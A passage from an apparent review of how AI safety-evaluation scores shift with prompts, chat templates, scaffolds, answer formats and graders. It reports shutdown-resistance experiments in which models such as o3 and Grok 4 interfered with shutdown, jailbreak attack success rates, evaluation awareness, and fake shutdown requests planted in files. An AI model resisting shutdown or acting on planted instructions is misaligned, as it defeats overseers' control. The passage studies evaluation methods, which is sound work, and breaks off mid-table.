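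Scores can change with text that users never see, such as the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with the template that Meta recommends, 85% with a popular software library's default template, and 47% with no system message.

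Part of such a gap may come from the attack, because GCG searches for text that works in one particular setup. In a test on Llama 2, Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a single space character could cut the attack's success rate by 28%, because part of the search was wasted on the misplaced space. A developer who introduced this fault between two releases could report a large safety gain without changing the model's weights.

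### What a system prompt changes

A safety instruction in the system prompt usually makes a model refuse more. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these explanations with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then:

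d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The study tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each in three degrees of clarity. Average c, which measures a model's tendency to answer rather than refuse, was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. It was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Average d′, which measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, varied less, and its changes differed from model to model. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of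 unsafe requests from 74.1% to 81.5% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%. A test with only unsafe requests would show a gain of 7.4 points, although the model had become no better at recognising harm.

Results in *PsychoSafe* (2026) fit this account. A safety prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while d′ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, a change small enough to be noise with a few hundred requests.

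The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with requests about biological research, compares four alternative system prompts on 36 requests and five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

The benefits and side effects of safety prompts also vary with the kind of test. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines scattered fragments. An instruction to consider harm improved all three models on these requests but had mixed effects on harmless ones. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that also take images, and found that safety prompts brought small and inconsistent gains. With one of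 these prompts, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless questions in one set.

d′ is therefore a better candidate than the refusal rate for comparing releases, because rewriting the system prompt changes it less. But the evidence for the strongest models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open-weight models 850 requests each, but gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30. Their method also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the model offered a safe alternative.

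### One test with and without a system prompt

*SimpleSafetyTests* consists of 100 blunt requests on subjects such as suicide, weapons and fraud. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave them to 15 models twice, once with no system prompt and once with a short safety prompt. Trained annotators labelled all 3,000 answers. On average, 25% of answers were unsafe without the prompt and 16% with it.

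The safety prompt affected the models very differently. Wizard-Mega's unsafe answers fell from 50% to 15% and Zephyr-β's from 36% to 17%, which cut the gap between them from 14 points to 2. Dolly v2 got slightly worse, rising from 69% to 73%. Mistral 7B fell to 10%, from 49% according to the paper's table or 46% according to its text. Mistral 7B had an advantage because its own developer had published the safety prompt.

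HELM Safety, a later Stanford leaderboard, used the same 100 requests without a system prompt, according to *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page from the Stanford research group AIMS. HELM Safety scores are comparable at most with the no-prompt half of the original results. Comparing a newer model's leaderboard score with the original 16% would ignore the safety prompt, whose average effect in 2023 was nine points. The leaderboard also used an automatic classifier instead of annotators to grade responses.

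### The shutdown tests

Wording also became the central issue in a dispute about whether AI models resist being turned off. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would shut down, which would leave the task unfinished. Palisade Research (2025) reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs when told to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given that instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without it.

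Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, because a model can't both finish its problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade then tried clearer wordings, which reduced the interference. But codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still interfered in 47% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

Other changes had puzzling effects. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt increased interference, although OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, treats this as a sign that an instruction is only one consideration among others that a model weighs. A warning that the model would "never run again" also increased interference in every model that Palisade tested with it. This could reflect a preference for survival, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the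 situation as fictional.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), they argue that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. They rewrote the instruction to say that the shutdown took precedence over everything else and that the model should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. Under the original instructions, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished their task.

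Palisade later extended its tests to 13 models in a paper by Schlatter and colleagues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that paper's main results. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* is a small replication from a one-week project on an AI safety course. The table lists the rates.

| Test | Model | Instruction about shutdown | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | o3 | None | 79% |
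| Palisade | codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47% |
| Schlatter and colleagues, from Thorstad | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | None | 88–95% |
| Same | o3 | Allow it | 2% |
| Same | GPT-5 | Allow it | 0% |
| Same | Grok 4 | Allow it | 72% |
| Same | Grok 4 | Allow it, even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Same | Grok 4 | Allow it, above any other instruction | 2% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 93% |
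| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | 16% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | It takes precedence, and how to comply | 0% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 15% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | DeepMind's wording, adapted | 0% |

The Gemini rates aren't comparable with the others because the DeepMind researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a harmless look around the computer, while Palisade and BlueDot counted only successful interference. This probably explains much of the difference between the DeepMind researchers' 16% for Gemini and Palisade's zero under a similar instruction.

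Their successful wording also made two changes at once, settling which instruction took priority and naming the one action that their rule counted as compliance. They had added the second part because Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently to accept the shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining the scoring rule. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than theirs in their own test, so two wordings that both look clear to a person can produce different rates of compliance.

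Palisade and DeepMind were closer on the cause of the behaviour than the dispute suggests. In the discussion of its post, Palisade said it didn't consider a survival drive a good explanation for most of the behaviour. The sharper disagreement was about whether a task-driven explanation is reassuring. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that theorists had always expected resistance to arise this way, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the risk is much more manageable if a plain instruction can override the behaviour. The experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how future models will behave with other goals.

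Thorstad adds that the test used a single task with no serious harm, and that most of the failures after a clear instruction came from one model, Grok 4. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI models in general resist shutdown, but the results do show that models differ in how they respond to the same instruction. Without an instruction, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all failed in 88% to 95% of runs. With the same added instruction, GPT-5 dropped to 0% and Grok 4 only to 72%, so the instruction lowered GPT-5's rate by at least 65 points more than Grok 4's. The test was otherwise the same for both, so this interaction reflects a difference between the models. "Grok 4 resists shutdown" would still be too broad, because adding one more sentence lowered its rate to 2%.

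Newer models fail less often, but their failure rates still depend on the scenario. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted six differently worded shutdown requests into records of software work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Even continuing the task or asking for a delay counted as a failure. Average failure rates were 0.8% on a set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The effect of wording varied by model. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed on 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while Kimi K3's highest failure rate, 7.4%, came with a message about an urgent fault elsewhere.

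Earlier runs without the signature check show how much an ambiguous scenario can distort a ranking. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed in 23.0% of cases without the check and 0.0% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 6.7% and 8.5%. Fable 5 therefore looks much worse than DeepSeek without the check and better with it. A further experiment, in which Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, suggests why. The right response was to ignore these requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26. Without a way to verify the sender, a test of obedience to shutdown also measures caution about strangers' instructions. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek, which stopped for 5 of the 32 fake requests, did fairly well on both obedience and caution.

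### Cues that reveal a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input belongs to a test. The DeepMind researchers found signs of it in the shutdown runs. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, there were fewer failures, and this possibility appeared in 89% of them.

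Experiments on wording are hard to interpret because a new sentence can change both what the model has to do and how much the situation looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who raised and lowered test awareness inside several models. Safety behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model. So if two models differ by six points in an obviously artificial scenario, the gap could shrink, grow or reverse in ordinary use.

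Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, varied such cues across 37 open-weight models. When they framed requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 points on average. On a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of the 140 framing effects they tested were statistically significant, and the largest increase in compliance was about 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect is real for some models and framings but far from universal.

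The average change was the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they detect a test. However, a hypothetical framing is an imperfect cue because it can also make the request seem less harmful. Nayan and colleagues also measured the correlations between different aspects of evaluation awareness. Only one of 15 was significant, but it was strong (−0.79). Models that showed more signs of detecting tests in their behaviour tended to be less resistant to changes of framing. Because the other aspects were only weakly related, Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably indicates how safe a model will be in deployment.

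More realistic scenarios are a partial remedy. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a shutdown scenario as a test when it was built from a real developer's session than when it was built from benchmark tasks.

### Choosing among wordings

An experiment that varies the prompt, often called a prompt ablation, can measure how much a model's score varies over a stated set of wordings. If a new release scores three points below its predecessor, but the two were tested with different wordings and paraphrasing alone shifts either model's score by ten points, the drop is almost no evidence of a change in the weights. If the new model scores lower than its predecessor on every wording, that is good evidence that the model changed.

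The range depends on which wordings the researchers tried. Zhou and colleagues found that one wording uncovered on average about 53% of the requests that drew a harmful answer in any of their five wordings, and three uncovered about 85%. They caution that these figures describe only those five wordings. Researchers can't draw a fair sample of wordings because nobody has a list of all the ways people might phrase a request and how often each occurs.

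The results also cannot show which wording is right. In the SimpleSafetyTests study, Mistral's developer offered a safety prompt, while the developers of Llama 2 recommended using none, to avoid needless refusals. An evaluator could reasonably give both models the same prompt, to compare them under the same conditions, or follow each developer's preference, to compare the models in their preferred setups.

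Researchers can often make a behaviour disappear or reappear by repeatedly rewriting a prompt, so a rate from the last of many attempts is weaker evidence than the same rate from a wording fixed in advance. The DeepMind researchers developed their instruction on Gemini and then applied it unchanged to o3 and o4-mini, so the results for those two models are better evidence than the Gemini results that the wording works in that test.

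## Controlled experiments on scaffolds and tools

A scaffold can change a score in more ways than a reworded prompt can, because it also controls how much of the question each model call contains and which answer reaches the grader. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras kept the models and test questions the same and changed only the scaffold, so any difference in scores comes from the scaffold and its built-in prompts, or from noise.

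The six models, in the versions available in February 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each answered 2,617 questions in each of four setups, giving 62,808 answers. Gringras discarded 2,696 of these, mostly because the wrong model had produced them, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the two-point equivalence margin before collecting the data, so readers can see that several of the predictions failed. For instance, Gringras had expected scaffolds to leave one of the four tests unaffected and safety to change smoothly as scaffolds grew more complex, but neither happened.

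The questions come from published test sets, and "safe" means something different in each. BBQ (800 questions) tests social bias with short passages about two people. Some passages contain the answer to the question that follows, and others leave it open. TruthfulQA (817 questions) covers subjects about which many people hold false beliefs. In a sycophancy set (500 questions), a user states personal details and opinions and then asks an opinion question, and the model passes if it doesn't agree with the user. The fourth set has 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which only sound dangerous. The first three sets are multiple-choice, so a matching rule reads the chosen letter. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the fourth. Gringras added 500 factual questions about AI as a control, to see whether a scaffold makes a model's answers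 worse in general.

### Four ways to put one question to a model

Suppose a BBQ-style passage mentions two tenants, Robert and Margaret, and the question is which of them forgot to pay the rent. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct option is "cannot be determined".

In the direct setup, the software calls the model once. The system prompt contains the test's instructions, and the user message contains the passage, the question and the three options. The model replies with a letter.

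In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes out its reasoning, chooses an action and receives the result, for up to five rounds. It has a calculator, a text search that covers only the prompt, and a scratchpad. The scaffold calls the model again only if the model has used one of these tools, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs. In the other three quarters, ReAct amounted to a single call with longer instructions.

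In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer. A second call sends the draft to the same model with a different system prompt, which tells it to act as a critic and look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The drafting model then receives the criticism and may revise its answer once.

Map-reduce is a common pattern for splitting up large jobs. One call breaks the task into sub-questions, such as what the passage reveals about Robert's payments and about Margaret's. Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks an answer letter.

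Gringras built plain default versions of all three scaffolds, without outside search, memory or tuning for a particular product. Each scaffold has its own internal prompts, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the sequence of calls.

### Effects on the scores

The table shows the share of safe or correct answers in the direct setup and the change in percentage points with each scaffold, averaged over the models. The changes for individual test sets are based only on questions that the same model answered in both setups.

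| Test set | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered scores by 0.8 points, within the registered margin of two points. Map-reduce lowered scores by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more failed answer for every 14 questions. Gringras repeated the analysis with different subsets of models and test sets and with different treatments of unreadable answers, and map-reduce scored lower in all 18 combinations.

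The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect obscures larger changes on individual test sets. A 4.1-point rise on TruthfulQA offsets much of a 7.6-point fall on BBQ. Leaving out TruthfulQA would change the average from −0.8 to about −3, well outside the margin. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test set pass the equivalence test on their own. The conclusion that this scaffold doesn't affect safety therefore applies only to this mixture of questions, and nobody chose the proportions to match real use.

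Averaging over models hides just as much. Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 15.5 points for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek, but raised it by 0.9 for Llama 4. The most striking reversal is in the sycophancy set. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because of a fault in the data, described below.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
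|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score falls by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rises by 18.8, which also changes the models' ranking. Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points in the direct setup but trails it by 13.6 under map-reduce, and its lead over Llama 4 shrinks from 38.0 points to 2.4. An evaluator who switched to map-reduce between two releases could therefore report a large gain or a large loss in safety, depending on the model tested.

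To explain why the effect has opposite signs in Opus and Llama 4, Gringras examined the sub-questions that the models wrote for their own workers. Some of these repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions. Opus wrote at least one such sub-question for 50.4% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. When the user's views carried over, Opus resisted agreeing 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. For Llama 4, the rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. This suggests a plausible explanation. Splitting a question into neutral parts removes the cues about which answer would please the user, but the cues remain if the model copies the user's politics into every part. The evidence is only an association, though. Gringras thought of the analysis after seeing the results, and the questions in which the views carried over may have been more likely to draw agreement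 anyway.

The choice of test set explains 15.1% of the variance in the verdicts, against 0.5% for the scaffold. The test set's large share is expected, since models pass 91% of one test set and 34% of another, and it does not show which model is safer. The interaction between scaffold and test set explains another 1.5%, three times as much as the scaffold alone, because map-reduce lowers scores on TruthfulQA and raises them on XSTest and OR-Bench.

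The generalizability coefficient for a single score averaged over the four sets is 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. This estimate is based on five models and changes a lot with small choices, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy set and dropping to 0 if the discarded records are included. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version of the study, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000 and concluded that separate reporting was a mathematical necessity. That conclusion was too strong even then, since the interval already extended to 0.752. The experiment has too few models to determine whether a composite score would be reliable.

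### The missing answer options

Most of the score loss under map-reduce was on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which are both multiple-choice, so Gringras traced what each call received. In 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the prompts for the first step contained answer options, but only eight of the 423 worker prompts that followed did. The worker that looks into Robert's payments is not told that "cannot be determined" is a possible answer. The reducer does receive the options, but it also receives answers from workers that did not have them.

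Two controls count against simpler explanations for the lower scores under map-reduce. In the first, each model received the whole question with an instruction to reason at length before answering. On 200 questions, this changed the scores of five models by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. In the second, three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. On questions in open-ended form, the models got 837 of 1,100 answers right this way and 843 with a single direct call. Making several calls did little harm on average as long as every call contained the full question.

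Gringras restored the missing answer options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to take them into account, and retested five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* first estimated that this recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. Gringras withdrew that range in a revision because the baselines contained repeated cases and unreadable answers, and because two of the models had answered a different set of questions. The October 2026 version compares each model's new answers with its direct and map-reduce answers to the same questions, and extracts all of them with one rule. In this comparison, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4.

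Losing the options thus seems to explain a good part of the drop for four of the models, but something else must be affecting Llama 4. We can't divide the drop more exactly, because the repaired prompts add an instruction as well as the options, so part of the recovery may come from the instruction, and the unrecovered part could have several causes.

The fall of 7.3 points is real for anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold. But most of it may never show up outside multiple-choice tests, because a person who types an ordinary question into a product supplies no list of options for the scaffold to lose. The fall is not evidence that models become less careful when software splits up their work.

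The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench needs the same caution. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe requests, down from 94.4%. Three quarters of the requests in this set are harmless, so a scaffold that makes a model more likely to comply with all requests will usually raise its score.

An average score can also hide a scaffold's effect on individual answers. On the control questions about AI, the average fell by only 0.8 points under map-reduce, but 30.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

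### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Because of the lost options, Gringras tested how much the answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options to choose from and once in their own words. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers. The questions about AI and those from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, serve as controls.

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
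|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The three safety sets score about 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended format. On sycophancy, the difference also depends on the model. Opus 4.6 rises from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 rises only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so GPT-5.2 trails by 15 points in the open-ended format but leads by 15 in the other. With only 70 sycophancy questions, neither lead is very secure by itself. The 30-point swing is more secure, because its 95% interval of about ±22 points excludes zero, even if each question counts only once and the calculation ignores the pairing of answers.

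Switching the format changes three things. The list that includes the flattering answer is gone, the model has to write a reply instead of picking a letter, and a judge replaces the extraction rule. A lenient judge could produce the whole gain without any change in the model's behaviour. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras replied that a lenient judge would also have raised the scores on the two controls, and neither rose. This is a fair argument against general leniency, but the judge could still have been lenient about sycophancy in particular, because each set of questions had its own grading instructions. The paper now concedes this and says that settling it would require people to regrade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

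The fall on MMLU is also partly an artefact. Three of the 50 questions refer to answer options that the open-ended version doesn't show, and excluding those questions reduces the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

In the first version of the study, Gringras reported a difference of +16.2 points on BBQ and emphasized it, because the models had seemed to differ in bias on the multiple-choice questions but were nearly perfect and almost indistinguishable in the open-ended format. The latest version puts the difference at +4.8 points. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both versions, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The multiple-choice scores for the other four sets did not change.

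A small follow-up experiment helps locate the error. It reused stored multiple-choice answers from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek to ten BBQ questions, 20 answers in total. An earlier version of the paper counted two of the 20 as safe, and the latest counts 15. The answers are the same, so the error was almost certainly in how the software scored BBQ's multiple-choice answers, and it accounted for more than two thirds of a headline finding about the behaviour of language models.

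A reader could have suspected the error earlier, because the models' scores on ambiguous multiple-choice BBQ questions didn't match. They got about 76% right by the first version's figures, but 96.6% in the main experiment, which used direct calls. Gringras had run 18 checks on the format result and reported that none had failed. However, the audit of stored BBQ answers looked for lenient grading in the open-ended replies, and the error was in the multiple-choice half of the comparison.

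A format effect remains after the correction, and it is still large for sycophancy. Gringras recommends that evaluators publish both scores. That would at least prevent someone from comparing one release's multiple-choice score with the next release's open-ended score and attributing the difference to training.

### What the reviewer is told to look for

The multi-agent scaffold lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points even though every call could see the options. Its critic is instructed to look for bias, so Gringras tested whether such instructions caused the drop. All six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions directly and then through three chains of calls. Each chain made the same four calls, and only the wording differed. The first chain used neutral wording, the second made a moderate request for review, and the third aggressively demanded that the model reconsider its answer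 for bias (on BBQ) or for misconceptions (on TruthfulQA).

With the aggressive wording, every model did worse on BBQ than in the direct setup. Opus 4.6 lost 2.3 points, GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 and Mistral Large 2 lost 22.0. The neutral chain, which used the same number of calls, caused almost no loss. On TruthfulQA, the aggressive wording helped every model, with gains ranging from 0.4 points for Opus, which was already at 98.3%, to 18.7 for Llama 4. The number of calls seems to have mattered on this benchmark too, at least for Llama 4, which gained 10.3 points with the neutral chain.

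*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* presents this result under a heading that claims a review for bias makes bias worse, but the details support a milder description. Most of the loss was on passages that contain the answer. If the passage states that Margaret forgot the rent, the correct answer is Margaret, but a model that has just been warned about bias tends to answer "cannot be determined". The share of such answers on these passages rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Mistral's score on them fell by 44 points, which is enough to account for its entire loss if they make up half of the set. The review made the models too cautious to report what they had read. This isn't prejudice, though BBQ counts it as an error and it would be one for many products.

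The main experiment shows the same pattern. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 67.4% on passages that contain the answer and rose from 96.6% to 98.5% on the ambiguous ones.

This experiment is weaker than the main one for two reasons. Gringras's registered plan called for new questions, but all 600 were already in the main data set, and the paper reports the results without the registered statistical tests. Still, the aggressive wording moved all six models' scores in the same direction within each test set, and the neutral chain's results make it unlikely that the extra calls caused the losses on BBQ.

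An evaluator therefore can't infer much about a scaffold's effect from its name. Gringras also tested DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions using LangChain, a popular software library for building agents. LangChain's map-reduce chain, in which the workers do see the original question, lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, or two correct answers. Gringras's own map-reduce lowered it by 28 points, or 14 correct answers, on the same questions. Two developers could both truthfully report that they had tested a model "with map-reduce" and get very different scores.

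### Faults in the study's own pipeline

Gringras has been unusually open about mistakes, which are some of the best evidence in the study because they show how much an unnoticed fault in the setup can affect the results.

In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro had the worst sycophancy result of all six models, with only 6.0% of its answers resisting the user. Gringras later discovered that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced all 2,000 of those answers, which nobody could have told from the scores alone. Removing them changed the average for direct calls from 29.2% to 33.8%. All three scaffolds had appeared to reduce sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points in the first version, but only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect in the corrected data. Another 66 records, from GPT-5.2, contained the prompt for a different question.

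Answer extraction caused the largest errors. In Gringras's comparison of software libraries for agents, two libraries differed by 48 points on the factual questions about AI. The extraction rule looked for a single capital letter, so in replies that began with words like "I can determine that" it read the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. This penalised only one of the libraries, because its replies were typically about 765 characters long, while the other's were usually just the letter. Fixing the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. In the same comparison, the software had left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a large increase in bias. Both apparent effects had a believable explanation. Gringras found the errors by reading the raw prompts and replies, and reports that the statistical robustness checks had missed the extraction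 bug.

Even a reasonable rule for extracting answers can change one model's score much more than the others'. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before giving its answer. When Gringras took the last option mentioned as the answer instead of the first, Llama 4's score on a set of BBQ questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. The other models' scores barely changed.

A configuration error also limited all scaffolds to 1,024 tokens per call, although the registered limit was 2,048. The effects seem to have been modest but uneven. Gringras reached Gemini through three services, and the software couldn't read 3.0% of multiple-choice answers from one and 0.6% from each of the other two. ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

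An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with a keyword rule instead of the judge that Gringras had registered. The two methods agreed only weakly on the 11,622 answers. The keyword rule flagged 39.3% of one group of map-reduce runs as leaking unsafe information in an intermediate step, while the judge flagged 4.4%. The keyword rule also showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points more lenient on borderline requests, whereas the judge's verdicts showed it becoming 3.6 points stricter.

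The study's setup may favor Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of the tested models and scored well. Gringras, the only author, built the pipeline mostly with Opus, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions. Small decisions about prompt layout or answer extraction could have unintentionally suited Opus. Leaving Opus out reduces the effect of map-reduce from −7.3 to −5.6 points and makes the other two averages statistically insignificant, but the main pattern remains. Excluding it can't remove a bias in Opus's own results, so a replication with a pipeline from another source would be more useful than any further analysis of these data. Mistral Large 2 is also less firmly identified than the other models, because Gringras accessed it through a "latest" name that doesn't fix a version.

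The study also covers only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, not dangerous capabilities, sabotage or deception. Gringras writes that tests of those may depend on the format too, but leaves open how much. The effects could be larger in those tests because agents depend more on their scaffolds, or smaller because the tests rarely use multiple-choice options that a scaffold could lose.

### Tools

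None of these experiments isolates the effect of tools. In the main comparison, only the ReAct scaffold has tools, and it also adds a new prompt and a loop. Its largest effect, a fall of 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench, could come from any of the three. Comparing a model's runs with and without tool use would not isolate the effect either, because the model decides when to use a tool and probably does so on different kinds of question. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated the contribution of scaffolds from observational data, a leaderboard of agent tests, and write that their data are too coarse to separate one component from another.

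The study's tools, a calculator and a scratchpad, also give a model no new way to do damage, so the small average effect of ReAct is no evidence of how a model behaves when it can send emails, run code or post comments. Such a model might refuse more often because the consequences are more obvious, or less often because it focuses on the task. A controlled test would keep the weights, wording and loop fixed and change only what the tools do. For example, one group of runs could have working tools, and another could have the same tool descriptions but tools that return an error.

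Such a test would also have to confirm that the model used the tools. Gringras considered adding a fourth scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, which lets a model work through its input from a programming console. In a trial with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped the scaffold from working in all 10 cases. The scores from those runs would have counted as results "with the scaffold", although the model never used it.

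## Regrading stored answers with different graders

Because a grader works on finished text, an evaluator can give a model's stored answers to a second grader without running the model again. Any change in the score then comes from the grading. This works even for models that their developers have retired. Testing a different scaffold does require running the model again, because a scaffold acts while the model is answering. In Inspect, a single command applies a new scorer to a stored log and by default keeps the old scores next to the new ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow*.

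Regrading stored answers works only if the log contains everything the new grader needs to read and the old grader played no part in producing the answers. In the Generation Exploitation attack, for example, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 answers for the judge. Another scoring model might have picked a different one, so regrading only the chosen answers would miss part of the effect of changing graders.

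### Eight graders and the same 900 answers

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) started with 100 harmful requests that drew a refusal when asked plainly, and combined each with nine published types of jailbreak. Two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered all 900 prompts. Eight graders then used the same written instructions (the rubric) to sort every answer into one of four classes: "refuse", "gibberish", "comply" and "evasive". An answer is "comply" if it contains the harmful information in a specific, usable form, and "evasive" if it neither refuses nor supplies that information.

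The compliance rate corresponds to the usual attack success rate. The non-refusal rate counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including the evasive ones.

| Grader | Compliance: Qwen | Compliance: Gemma | Non-refusal: Qwen | Non-refusal: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
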